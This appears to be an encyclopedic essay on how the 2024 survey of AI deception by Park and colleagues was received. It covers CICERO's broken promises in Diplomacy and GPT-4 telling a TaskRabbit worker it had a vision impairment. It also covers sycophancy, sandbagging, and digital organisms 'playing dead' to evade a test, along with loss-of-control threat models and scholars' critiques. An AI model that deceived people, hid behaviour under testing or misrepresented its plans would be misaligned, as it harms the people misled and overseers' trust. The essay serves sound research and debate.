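# How the 2024 survey "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" was received and criticised

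## What the survey claimed and how it defined deception

*AI deception* (2024), by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, argued that a range of AI systems had already learned to deceive people and that governments should therefore regulate such systems more strictly. Most of the survey's evidence comes from experiments that other researchers ran for their own purposes. The only original part is a reading of game transcripts from CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy. The five authors posted a preprint in August 2023, and the journal Patterns published the paper on 10 May 2024.

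Peter S. Park was then a postdoctoral fellow in AI existential safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and director of the organisation StakeOut.AI, according to *AI Deception*, a summary he and Aidan O'Gara published with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Park and O'Gara, 2023). Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, was at the Australian Catholic University. The other three authors were at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco: O'Gara, a research engineer; Michael Chen; and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. Chen later worked on policy at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. His METR staff page now lists him as a former employee, and his profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme, lists him as AI science adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services.

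The survey began as a much narrower project. Park had the idea of challenging Meta's claim that CICERO was honest, and he pursued it with Chen and Hendrycks. Hendrycks then suggested widening it into a survey, and Goldstein and O'Gara joined. Park and Goldstein did most of the planning and writing. Chen ran the fact-finding experiments on CICERO and helped with the section on making AI systems less deceptive. This history explains why the paper is uneven, with one original investigation and many short accounts of other people's results. Readers can check the CICERO claim against the transcripts, and nearly all the other claims against the original studies.

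### The definition

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in the pursuit of some ...". The wording is identical in the abstracts of the preprint and the published version.

The word "systematic" in the survey's definition excludes isolated mistakes. A chatbot that gets one date wrong has caused a false belief, but one error doesn't show that it will get the next date wrong. Park and colleagues require a regular pattern that connects the false beliefs to outcomes the system's training or functioning promotes. In an appendix to the preprint, they argue that the false beliefs in their examples are too closely tied to such outcomes to be coincidences.

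The "false beliefs" in the definition are the audience's. The definition does not depend on what the system believes, if anything, and the system need not make a false statement. In Hoodwinked, a text-based murder game that O'Gara designed, language models playing the killer often remarked how sad a victim's death was. Such remarks were not false, but they made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues think it reasonable to call a consistent pattern of this sort deceptive.

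"Some outcome other than the truth" is the loosest phrase of the three. The outcome can be victory in a game or the approval of a human rater. For a large language model (a system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer people's requests), it can be an accurate guess at how a text continues. On a strict reading, then, a model trained only to predict text always pursues an outcome other than the truth, and whether it counts as deceptive depends on whether its falsehoods are systematic. Park and colleagues raise the objection that imitating human text may be the only way to get accurate answers out of a model, and reply that they are concerned with cases where imitation reliably steers the model away from true answers.

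The definition does not require intention. On the traditional account, a liar says something he believes is false and intends the listener to believe it. Park and colleagues omit these conditions because researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and because the risks they care about do not depend on the answer. In a summary of the preprint on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Park, Goldstein and colleagues offered a more informal test: whether a system engages in "behavior that would be treated as deceptive if demonstrated by a human being". The formal definition and the informal test can give different results. Few people would call someone a deceiver if he read that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and repeated it, but the preprint counts a language model that regularly repeats the same misconception as deceptive.

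Park and colleagues use the term "learned deception" to distinguish their subject from two more familiar sources of falsehood, confabulation and deepfakes. Chatbots confabulate when they produce fluent but false answers, such as a reference to a book that does not exist, without the error serving any end. Deepfakes are fabricated images, videos or recordings, for which a person chooses the falsehood and uses an AI system as a tool. Learned deception comes from training and can arise without anyone asking for it. It is fairly easy to distinguish from a deepfake but harder to distinguish from confabulation, because, as Park and colleagues note in the preprint, training on ratings can push a model towards plausible, convincing answers at the expense of honest ones. A confabulated answer that exists because raters liked confident answers seems to fit both categories.

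### Special-use systems

The survey sorts its examples into two groups. CICERO, which plays the game Diplomacy, comes first in the group of systems built for one particular task. Diplomacy is set in Europe before the First World War, and Meta describes it as a combination of Risk, poker and the television show Survivor. Seven players each command the forces of a great power and try to win a majority of the "supply centres" on the map. There are no dice. In each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their moves at once. Their agreements are not binding, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper in Science that introduced CICERO. A player therefore finds out whether an ally has kept a promise only after the moves are made.

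CICERO combines a language model that writes messages with a planning module that chooses moves. Meta's researchers entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than double the human players' average, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Meta had meant it to be largely honest, but Park and colleagues found transcripts in which it agreed with one player to attack another, then offered the second player an alliance.

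The other game-playing cases are simpler. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, exploited players' inability to see the whole map by feinting in one direction and attacking in another. Pluribus, a poker system from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, scared other players into folding by betting heavily without the best cards. A negotiating system that Mike Lewis and colleagues trained at Meta in 2017 feigned interest in items it had no use for so that it could later "concede" them. Lewis and colleagues themselves said it had learned to deceive without anyone designing it to.

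Bluffs and feints are legitimate moves in poker and StarCraft, and every player expects them. Park and colleagues concede that it is "not so surprising" for a system to become deceptive when its training rewards deception. AlphaStar and Pluribus are good evidence that training can produce deceptive tactics, but not that a system will deceive against its designers' wishes. The survey's better example of that is a simulated robot hand that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained on human approval. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human rater as if it had grasped the ball, and the rater approved. The hand was not competing against anyone, so it does not fit well with the preprint's abstract, which describes special-use systems as "built for specific competitive situations". The published abstract omits those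 words.

Park and colleagues' preprint also includes the simulated organisms that "played dead". It describes a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants of an AI, which the AI agents learned to cheat by hiding their speed whenever the test was running. Park and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Their account differs a little from its source, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs.

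Charles Ofria, one of those researchers, was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) adapt to high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria eventually worked out that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so a fair share of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced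 its ancestors.

Ofria's test was thus an experimental control, not a test of whether the organisms were safe. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, meaning a measure that fails to capture what the researcher wanted. It still fits the behavioural definition reasonably well, because the behaviour was regular, it helped the organisms replicate, and for a time Ofria wrongly believed that he had blocked all improvement. It also shows selection producing different behaviour inside and outside a test, which is what Park and colleagues worry about. But their label, "cheating the safety test", makes the example sound closer to the testing of modern AI systems than it was.

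### Language models

The preprint distinguishes four kinds of deception in general-purpose systems: strategic deception, sycophancy, imitation and unfaithful reasoning. Park and colleagues call strategic deception the paradigm case and admit that the other three are "more complex", because a system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs.

The best-known strategic case involves OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested the model, asked it to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 found a worker through the errand service TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a human evaluator gave the model several hints when it got stuck, but they stress that no one had suggested lying.

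Other strategic examples used setups that encouraged the model more strongly to deceive. In a test by Thilo Hagendorff, a burglar asks which room holds the expensive item. The prompt states that the model wants to protect that item and gives it two rooms to point to. GPT-4 chose the misleading room 98.33% of the time, and less advanced models did so less reliably. The test is useful for measuring whether a model can work out which answer would mislead, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would mislead someone unprompted. The same is true of Hoodwinked, a game in which the killer has to lie to win.

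Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user and then a political question, and the models tended to voice the opinion someone of that background would likely hold. Larger models did this more, but further reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, did not increase it. From these results, Park and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be a sophisticated form of imitation.

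Imitation covers errors where a model repeats a falsehood because people often write it, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues also include "sandbagging", by which they mean giving less accurate answers to users who seem less educated.

In unfaithful reasoning, a model's explanation does not match what drove its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 pairs of short stories about a Black man and a white woman, and asked who was trying to buy drugs. They swapped the suspicious details between the two characters. The model picked the Black man either way, justifying each choice with whatever detail the story gave about him and never mentioning race. Park and colleagues liken this to human self-deception, though they grant that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

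### Risks and proposals

Park and colleagues group the dangers under malicious use, structural effects and loss of control. Malicious use means people exploiting deceptive systems, for instance to run scams tailored to each victim or to tamper with elections. Structural effects would build up more slowly, as users settle into false beliefs that sycophantic systems keep confirming, grow more polarised, or hand over more and more decisions to software that avoids telling them anything unwelcome. The most speculative danger is loss of control, in which a system might behave well in testing in order to be released and later use deception to gain power over people.

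Park and colleagues' main policy proposal is that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, should by default treat systems capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". High-risk systems are subject to requirements such as risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight, while unacceptable-risk systems are banned. Park and colleagues also call for "bot-or-not" laws requiring companies to disclose when a customer is talking to a machine and to label AI-generated content. Finally, they want funding for research into making models less deceptive and into detecting deception, either by checking a model's answers for consistency or by comparing its output with its internal representations.

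The preprint calls for strict scrutiny of systems capable of any of the four kinds of deception, including sycophancy and imitation. By the survey's own evidence, this covers most large language models of 2023, so the proposal would in effect treat general-purpose chatbots as high-risk by default. A definition limited to strategic deception would support a narrower rule.

Park and colleagues would not exempt game-playing systems, because the research behind them can feed into later products. They suggest that an ethics board might have asked Meta whether a game of conquest and betrayal was the right place to study cooperation. They also accuse Meta of persuading the editors and reviewers of Science to publish a falsehood, namely that it had built CICERO to be honest.

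## Press coverage, Meta's response and the test of the CICERO findings

### The headlines

Cell Press, the publisher of Patterns, announced the survey in a press release that quoted Park as saying that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception". Live Science used the phrase as the headline of Nicholas Fearn's article, *Master of deception*, and Courthouse News, an American legal news service, also quoted it. According to a line under Fearn's headline, large language models had mastered deception in games, but two of the three game-playing systems in the article, AlphaStar and Pluribus, are not language models.

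Some reports credited the survey to MIT alone, although Park was the only one of its five authors there. The digest of Hannah Devlin's Guardian report on MIT News, the university's own site, credits "an analysis by MIT researchers". Ahmed's article for ProPakistani, *Meta's AI and ChatGPT Are Capable of Tricking Us*, made a further error by saying that MIT researchers "have tested some of the most popular AI models". The survey drew its language-model results from separate studies, mostly by other researchers.

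The Courthouse News reporter identified the authors correctly. Park told the reporter that the inquiry began when he read Meta's paper in Science and found its sentence about CICERO's honesty "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", because a well-timed betrayal is such an advantage in Diplomacy. The reporter also wrote that the Alignment Research Center had programmed GPT-4 to manipulate a freelance worker, but soon afterwards quoted the survey's statement that the model had received "no suggestions to lie". Park added his own speculations about human extinction and about a traffic-management system that might run autonomous cars off the road, but no experiment in the survey bears directly on them.

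Williams (2024) was more reserved in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us*, written for MIT Technology Review. Williams wrote that talk of deception might suggest that the models have intent, and added, "They don't." The survey's definition of deception does not require intent, so the two conflict less than they seem to, but Park and colleagues leave open whether models have intent, whereas Williams denies it. Harry Law, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the survey, told Williams it was good research "for showing that deception is possible". A collection of examples cannot show how likely the resulting harms are or how they would come about, and Law said that finding this out was the next step.

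### Meta's answer

Meta's spokesperson told Williams that CICERO was purely a research project, built solely to play Diplomacy, and that the company had released the project's materials under a noncommercial licence. The statement ended, "We have no plans to use this research or its learnings in our products." Agence France-Presse received much the same statement, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

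According to the Taipei Times report, Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions, while Williams wrote that Meta "neither confirmed nor denied" it. Williams's wording is safer, because declining to contest a claim does not mean conceding it. Meta offered the reassurance that CICERO only plays Diplomacy, so it can only betray people in that game. Yet Meta had earlier described, on its project page for CICERO, the potential for similar technology to power agents in the metaverse, its planned virtual world, that could teach people skills and "negotiate on their behalf". The 2024 statement rules out product plans at that date, but it does not address the concern raised in the survey that research of this kind feeds into later systems.

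The defences of CICERO's honesty date from 2022, before the survey existed. In the Science paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reported a tweet by team member Mike Lewis, who said that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind...". When the team took questions on Reddit that December, under the name MetaAI_Official, one member wrote that CICERO did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because it "may change its mind about what moves to make". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that CICERO had only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant each message when it sent it and its plan changed later.

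"Largely honest" allows for exceptions, and Lewis's promise is limited by the word "intentionally". Vice's early 2023 article *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* dropped both qualifications and stated that "Cicero does not lie". Goff had told Vice that CICERO performed better when it was honest, even when it openly announced an attack. So before the survey appeared, some of the press had accepted Meta's account about as readily as other reporters later accepted Park's.

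### How CICERO's messages depended on its plans

Whether "it changed its mind" is a good defence depends on how CICERO worked. Bakhtin and colleagues designed its planning module to choose an intent, a set of moves for CICERO and the player it was talking to. For the current turn, CICERO's part of the intent was the move it expected to make. The language model then wrote a message to fit the intent. The module recalculated the intent every time CICERO sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn CICERO played its part of the latest version. A promise could therefore match the plan when CICERO sent it but be out of date after the next message. The procedure that Bakhtin and colleagues describe did not require CICERO to tell the other player that the plan had changed.

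When CICERO settled on a move, its past conversations counted for something, but not much. It picked the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is how well the action should turn out, given what the other players will probably do. The term τ(*a*) is the probability that a human in CICERO's seat would choose that action after the same conversations, so it tends to be low for a move that breaks a promise. The number λ sets the weight of this second term. Bakhtin and colleagues set λ at 0.003 for CICERO's own choice, lower than the values they used for predicting other players, and say this gave CICERO "more leeway to deviate". In effect, CICERO predicted that other players would stick to their conversations more closely than it stuck to its own. It also did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so its planning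 left out the future harm of losing an ally's trust.

Goff's claim that CICERO meant its messages has other weak points. The planning module supplied CICERO's intended moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a separate model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year's moves did not rest on any plan of CICERO's. The language model also did not always follow the intent it received. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages from 126 game situations to be consistent with the plan. In another test, a filter for contradictory messages caught 65% of them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

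Meta also gave CICERO a second filter, to stop it from giving away its plans to an enemy. For each candidate message, the system estimated how the other players would respond and discarded messages that made CICERO's intended move less advantageous. This check would tend to reject a warning to the victim of an attack but could allow a reassuring message. CICERO therefore chose its messages partly by their effect on the outcome of the game. This wasn't an instruction to lie, but it is close to what the survey means by pursuing an outcome other than the truth.

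### The three transcripts

Park and colleagues call their first case premeditated deception. CICERO, playing France, agreed with the human playing Germany to invade the North Sea, next to England. It then promised England that it would defend it if anyone invaded those waters. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO made the promise after it had planned the betrayal.

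"Cannot" is a little too strong, because the planning module recalculated after every message. In principle, the plan could have changed to favour England while CICERO made one promise, then changed back. But that reading is strained, given how well the three steps fit together. The second filter offers a more natural explanation, which is that the message survived because it lowered England's guard and so helped the attack. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of the intents behind each message could be. Goff's remarks on Reddit indicate that Meta's researchers could watch CICERO's plans alongside its messages.

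The "changed its mind" defence is stronger in the second case. Again playing as France, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues count this as a betrayal under their standard for an honest commitment, which requires the speaker to be honest when making it and then to uphold it. The second requirement is too strict. If someone agrees to share a lift to work and then calls the night before to say that the car has broken down, they have broken a commitment but deceived nobody. A change of plan is deceptive if the speaker lets the other person go on relying on the old one.

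CICERO does badly even by this milder standard, as Park and colleagues report no warning to England. In a similar case they describe, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. The reply is poor evidence that CICERO changed its plan for this reason, because Bakhtin and colleagues say that their intents gave them little control over how it explained its actions.

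In the third case, CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when CICERO came back, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of plan cannot explain this answer, which was false when CICERO gave it and did not concern a move in the game. A language model trained on human players' chat could easily produce such an excuse by imitation. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, but one false excuse is not the systematic pattern that their definition of deception requires.

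### Counting broken promises

Park and colleagues chose these transcripts because they contain betrayals, so the transcripts cannot show how often CICERO betrayed anyone. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues published a count in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), three months after the survey came out in *Patterns*. They do not cite the survey. They wanted to find out whether CICERO had mastered communication in Diplomacy or only the moves.

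The researchers ran 24 games in which CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats and humans filled the other 69. The human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game, knew they would face a machine. They labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked whether they thought each message they received was a lie. The players exchanged 27,665 messages. CICERO won 20 games.

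To find broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a language parser to extract the moves a player promised in a message, and compared these with the player's final orders. They counted every promised move that the player did not make, whatever the reason. This includes unannounced changes of plan, which they treat as deceptive because the other player may still be acting on the promise. The count is therefore a fair test of the "changed its mind" defence, because it includes broken promises that CICERO meant when it made them.

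The last column of this table corrects their figures for the detector's errors.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.55% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.42% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 0.88% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The correction matters because the detector's flags were wrong about half the time. In a check of about 4,800 messages, an expert agreed with 20 of the 39 it flagged, a precision of 0.51. It also missed 8 of the 28 broken commitments the expert found, for a recall of 0.71. If both figures hold for CICERO's messages to humans, about 27 of the 53 flagged cases (53 × 0.51) were real broken commitments. Those 27 would be 71% of the true total, making that total about 38, or 0.55% of 6,960 messages. The estimate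 is rough because it rests on only 39 flagged messages.

The correction shrinks every rate by the same proportion, so CICERO still appears more reliable than the humans. That ranking could change if the detector made more mistakes with one kind of writer than the other. Wongkamjan and colleagues found, for instance, that the parser sometimes produced made-up moves when a player answered only "Sure".

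The comparison also depends on counting broken promises per message. CICERO wrote about twice as many messages per player as the humans did, which lowers its rate. The detector flagged 130 messages from 99 CICERO players, or 1.3 each, and 98 messages from 69 humans, or 1.4 each, so CICERO broke its word about as often per player as the humans did. Many messages also contain no promise. About half of the 8,878 human utterances that the researchers annotated to train their parser did not mention any intended move, so the share of promises that CICERO broke must be higher than the share of its messages that broke a promise.

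None of this suggests that CICERO was a master of deception, and it was even weaker at persuasion. Humans persuaded other humans to adopt a suggested move in 21.1% of attempts, while CICERO persuaded humans in 10.9%. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in an interview with the University of Southern California that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous." *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) also quotes him as calling CICERO's messages over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. If May is right, many of CICERO's false statements would be a by-product of imitating Diplomacy players rather than part of a strategy.

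Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much talking helped CICERO to win, in 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France, the strongest power, gave a copy 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, a middling one. The best form of communication gave 0.2 more than sending random messages from old games, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This casts some doubt on the claim by Park and colleagues that repeated deception helped CICERO to an overwhelming victory in the game with the North Sea plot. But copies of CICERO may react to a false promise differently from a human playing England, so deception could still have decided that game.

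The human players took 14.4% of CICERO's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, so they would probably have agreed with Park. But their suspicions are a poor guide to who was lying, since humans reported telling each other 45 deliberate lies and the recipients spotted five. The players knew that machines were in the game and became good at identifying them, so they may have distrusted CICERO because it was a machine, or because its messages did not match its moves. They also marked 273 of their own messages to CICERO as lies.

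A single sound transcript is enough to support the claim that CICERO deceived England in one game, so a low rate of broken commitments can't show that the North Sea plot didn't happen. The rate is relevant to broader claims, such as the survey's statement that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies", but the detector has serious limits. It compares promised moves with actual moves and looks back only one message, so it would miss an alliance offered in bad faith, a deception that builds up over a long conversation, or the girlfriend excuse. When an expert reviewed messages from four of the games, only 3 of the 75 that their human senders had marked as lies counted as broken commitments. CICERO could not mark its own lies, so there is no comparable figure for how many of its deceptions the detector missed.

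## Whether the definition treats machines as people

Five academics at British universities disagreed about whether "deception" is the right word for what a machine does, a question that counting broken promises cannot settle. They gave their views in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, a set of comments for journalists from May 2024.

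### The first reactions

Anthony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, thought that Park and colleagues had avoided anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human traits they lack, because their definition requires only that a system's behaviour create false beliefs, not that the system know it is lying. He noted that people have anthropomorphised machines since Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot of the 1960s. Cohn found the survey's argument convincing on those terms and its results unsurprising, since language models learn from books and plays full of deceit. But he said it is much harder in practice to check whether a system says what it "believes" than whether its statements are true, because nobody can simply read off what a language model represents as true.

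Michael Rovatsos, professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He objected to words such as "sycophancy" and "betrayal", arguing that AI systems have no concept of deceiving and no intention to do it. He added that the rules of poker and Diplomacy allow bluffing and backstabbing, and that the players know this. The best reply is that the survey's definition requires neither a concept nor an intention. The rules of a game also affect whether a deception is wrong more than whether it is a deception. A poker player who folds to a bluff accepted that risk by playing, but the bluff still fooled him. The objection to the vocabulary still holds, because "betrayal" suggests disloyalty, which is not part of a purely behavioural definition. Rovatsos himself wrote of "AI capabilities to deceive" a few lines later, which suggests that the word "deceive" is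 hard to avoid.

Daniel Chavez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, argued that the survey attributed deception to the wrong party. The systems it describes were doing what their training environments rewarded, and he considered whoever gives a system its goals to be part of that system. He asked which was more deceptive, a program that excels at Diplomacy or the company that tried to persuade people it wouldn't lie to win. Park and colleagues are unlikely to defend the company, since they accuse Meta of publishing a falsehood, and the duties they propose would fall on developers. They also have a reason to describe a system's behaviour separately from its makers' choices. The researchers who trained the simulated robot hand set the reward but did not ask for a hand that only appeared to grasp the ball, and that behaviour needs a name even if the researchers are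 responsible for it.

Harin Sellahewa, dean of computing, law and psychology at Buckingham, doubted that any of the systems had acted intentionally, in the sense of being consciously aware. The definition doesn't require intention, so this doubt doesn't count against it. But Sellahewa also complained that the survey says too little about the guardrails these systems supposedly evaded, so readers can't tell whether those limits were sound or vague. This second objection holds, because the preprint has two sentences on CICERO's safeguards. Meta's own paper in Science suggests the limits were vague, since one of the filters on CICERO's messages protected its planned moves but not the player it was about to attack. Heba Sailem, the fifth academic, accepted the case as presented and worried that deception can develop even when training aims to prevent it.

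### The critique by Bender and Mitchell

The fullest attack came on 20 May 2024, in an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, read through the published version and objected as they went. Bender thought the paper should never have passed peer review.

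A box at the head of the published paper defines deception as inducing false beliefs in others "to accomplish some outcome other than the truth". Bender's first objection was that "to" here means "in order to", which gives the system a purpose after all. She is right about the grammar, but a purpose clause doesn't always imply a mind. People say that a thermostat switches on the boiler to keep the room warm without supposing that it intends anything. Park and colleagues give their phrase a similar sense in the preprint's appendix, which requires only that the outcome be involved in the system's training or functioning.

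The second objection is more serious. Mitchell liked the paper's statement that its definition does not require beliefs and desires, but found that the rest of the paper relied on them anyway. Bender guessed that the disclaimer was added to satisfy a reviewer. That is unlikely, because the preprint already contained it nine months before publication, along with an appendix defending it. Mitchell is right about the inconsistency, though. The preprint calls CICERO "an expert liar" and says it made a commitment it "never intended to keep". Under the heading "AIs purposefully lying", it describes an experiment in which researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that correlated with truthfulness, subtracted it, and got the model to say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. The experiment shows that something inside the model affects whether it tells the truth,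 but the purpose was that of the researchers, who had altered the model to produce the falsehood.

The survey's categories have the same problem as its vocabulary. Park and colleagues describe strategic deception, their paradigm case, as deception that a system uses because it has reasoned that this can promote a goal. Only a system with goals can do that, so the most important subcategory is not neutral about minds, even though the general definition may be. Park was even less guarded when he spoke to the press about AI systems: "Deception helps them achieve their goals."

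Bender went too far in the other direction about CICERO. She said that one would not expect its messages to match any commitments unless it tracked the game and fitted its words to its next move. She assumed that it did not do this because it contained a language model. In fact, CICERO's planning module chose moves and its language model wrote messages to fit them. The phrase "never intended to keep" can therefore be read as the checkable claim that CICERO's promise already differed from its plan when it sent the message. One can make that claim without deciding whether such a plan is an intention in the human sense.

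Mitchell's point about training data is stronger. Meta had trained CICERO on what it called a "truthful" subset of human games. By Mitchell's account, Meta selected these conversations with a classifier given no labelled examples, using signs such as a player writing "You just lied to me", and did not report how accurate the selection was. This method would miss any lie that the victim didn't notice or didn't mention. If she is right, CICERO is poor evidence for the survey's lesson that systems can learn to deceive even when people try to make them honest, because the selection may have removed little of the deceit from the training data. The transcripts would still show that CICERO misled people.

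Both critics also thought the survey should have focused on people rather than machines. Mitchell said it documents people believing systems they should not trust, and Bender added that harm comes from people's use of automation. She noted that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, investigates companies for deceiving customers, whereas the survey recommends that it investigate deception by AI. She feared that talk of scheming machines would waste lawmakers' limited attention. Her warning about policy is fair, but misplaced trust doesn't explain every case. The person rating the robot hand was not gullible, since the hand seemed to hold the ball when seen from the camera's angle.

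The critics did agree with parts of the survey. Mitchell gave the authors "kudos" for finding deceptive conversations she had not known about in CICERO's games, and concluded that Meta had "deceived the public" about its system. Bender agreed with the proposed bot-or-not laws on disclosing the use of AI, and Rovatsos had asked for much the same rule.

### The survey's defence

In their appendix, Park and colleagues offer four defences, each of which assumes less about machine minds than a critic might expect. The first is that their definition requires only a regular pattern of false beliefs, not goals. This defends the definition against the objection that machines have no intentions, but it does not justify the passages that refer to intentions anyway.

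Park and colleagues then argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals after all. Functionalism, the leading view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, regardless of what the system that has it is made of. Mammals, birds and octopuses can all feel pain, for example, though their brains differ greatly. On one version, which Park and colleagues take from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They add that if we cannot explain a machine's behaviour well without beliefs and desires, we have good reason to think it has them.

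The examples Park and colleagues chose weaken their functionalist argument. One is CICERO's girlfriend excuse, which they explain by a goal of winning trust. Mitchell attributed it to imitation of human chat, in which hardly anyone reports that their system went down. By the appendix's own standard, an excuse that can be explained without a goal is no reason to think CICERO had one. GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment is a better example, because it answered an unexpected question in a way that served the task. Park and colleagues also grant that stricter theories, such as Jerry Fodor's, require inner representations with particular properties, and that whether AI systems have them is an open question. The functionalist argument therefore counts against Bender's flat statement that the systems have no beliefs or desires, but it does not establish that CICERO or GPT-4 had any.

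The third defence addresses a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that language models play roles and do not believe what they say. Park and colleagues reply that a role-playing system can adopt a deceptive role, sometimes unexpectedly, and that the role can do harm. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks role-play removes the problem, because people can still lose money to a model playing a swindler.

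Finally, they address the 2021 argument by Bender and her colleagues that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without meaning anything by them. Park and colleagues answer that even a parrot's outputs can give people true or false beliefs, and that researchers can test which kind a model produces. That is correct, but such tests only separate accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, so a critic could accept them all and call the model unreliable rather than deceptive. To show deception, Park and colleagues still have to show that the falsehoods serve some outcome.

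None of the four arguments is about responsibility, so Chavez Heras and Bender could accept them all and still argue that the survey directs attention away from the people who build and sell these systems.

### The organisms that played dead

Mitchell had also looked up one of the survey's sources, the anecdote about Charles Ofria's digital organisms. In the passage Bender read out, the published survey calls it a surprising case of "AI learning to deceive" and says the organisms were "pretending to be slower replicators". Mitchell said the study did not show this. According to her, Ofria had left the inputs in his test environment unchanged, and so had himself given the organisms "the features to say don't replicate".

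The source's account is closer to the survey's than to Mitchell's. In an anecdote titled "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test", Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and halt their replication, "in effect 'playing dead'" as if facing a predator. Mitchell read out a sentence as a quotation, but its second half, about a test environment where the organisms "should not be replicating", is not in the anecdote. Nobody had told them not to replicate, and halting replication during the test saved them from deletion. Bender objected that the survey's verb "realized" presents the organisms' recognition of the test as a fact, but Lehman and colleagues also state it as a fact.

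The organisms could act differently under test because the inputs never changed. That doesn't make the behaviour any less misleading, since a Volkswagen also needed some sign that it was in an emissions test. The unchanging inputs also explain only the first stage, because some organisms still got past the test after Ofria randomised the inputs.

Mitchell is right that the survey's wording goes beyond its source. The survey uses "pretending" without the source's qualification "in effect", and "AI learning to deceive" is the survey's description, not Ofria's.

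### Lessons from ape language

A year later, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, raised the worry about over-interpretation again, with more attention to method. It compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers emphasised that she had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been prompting him without knowing it.

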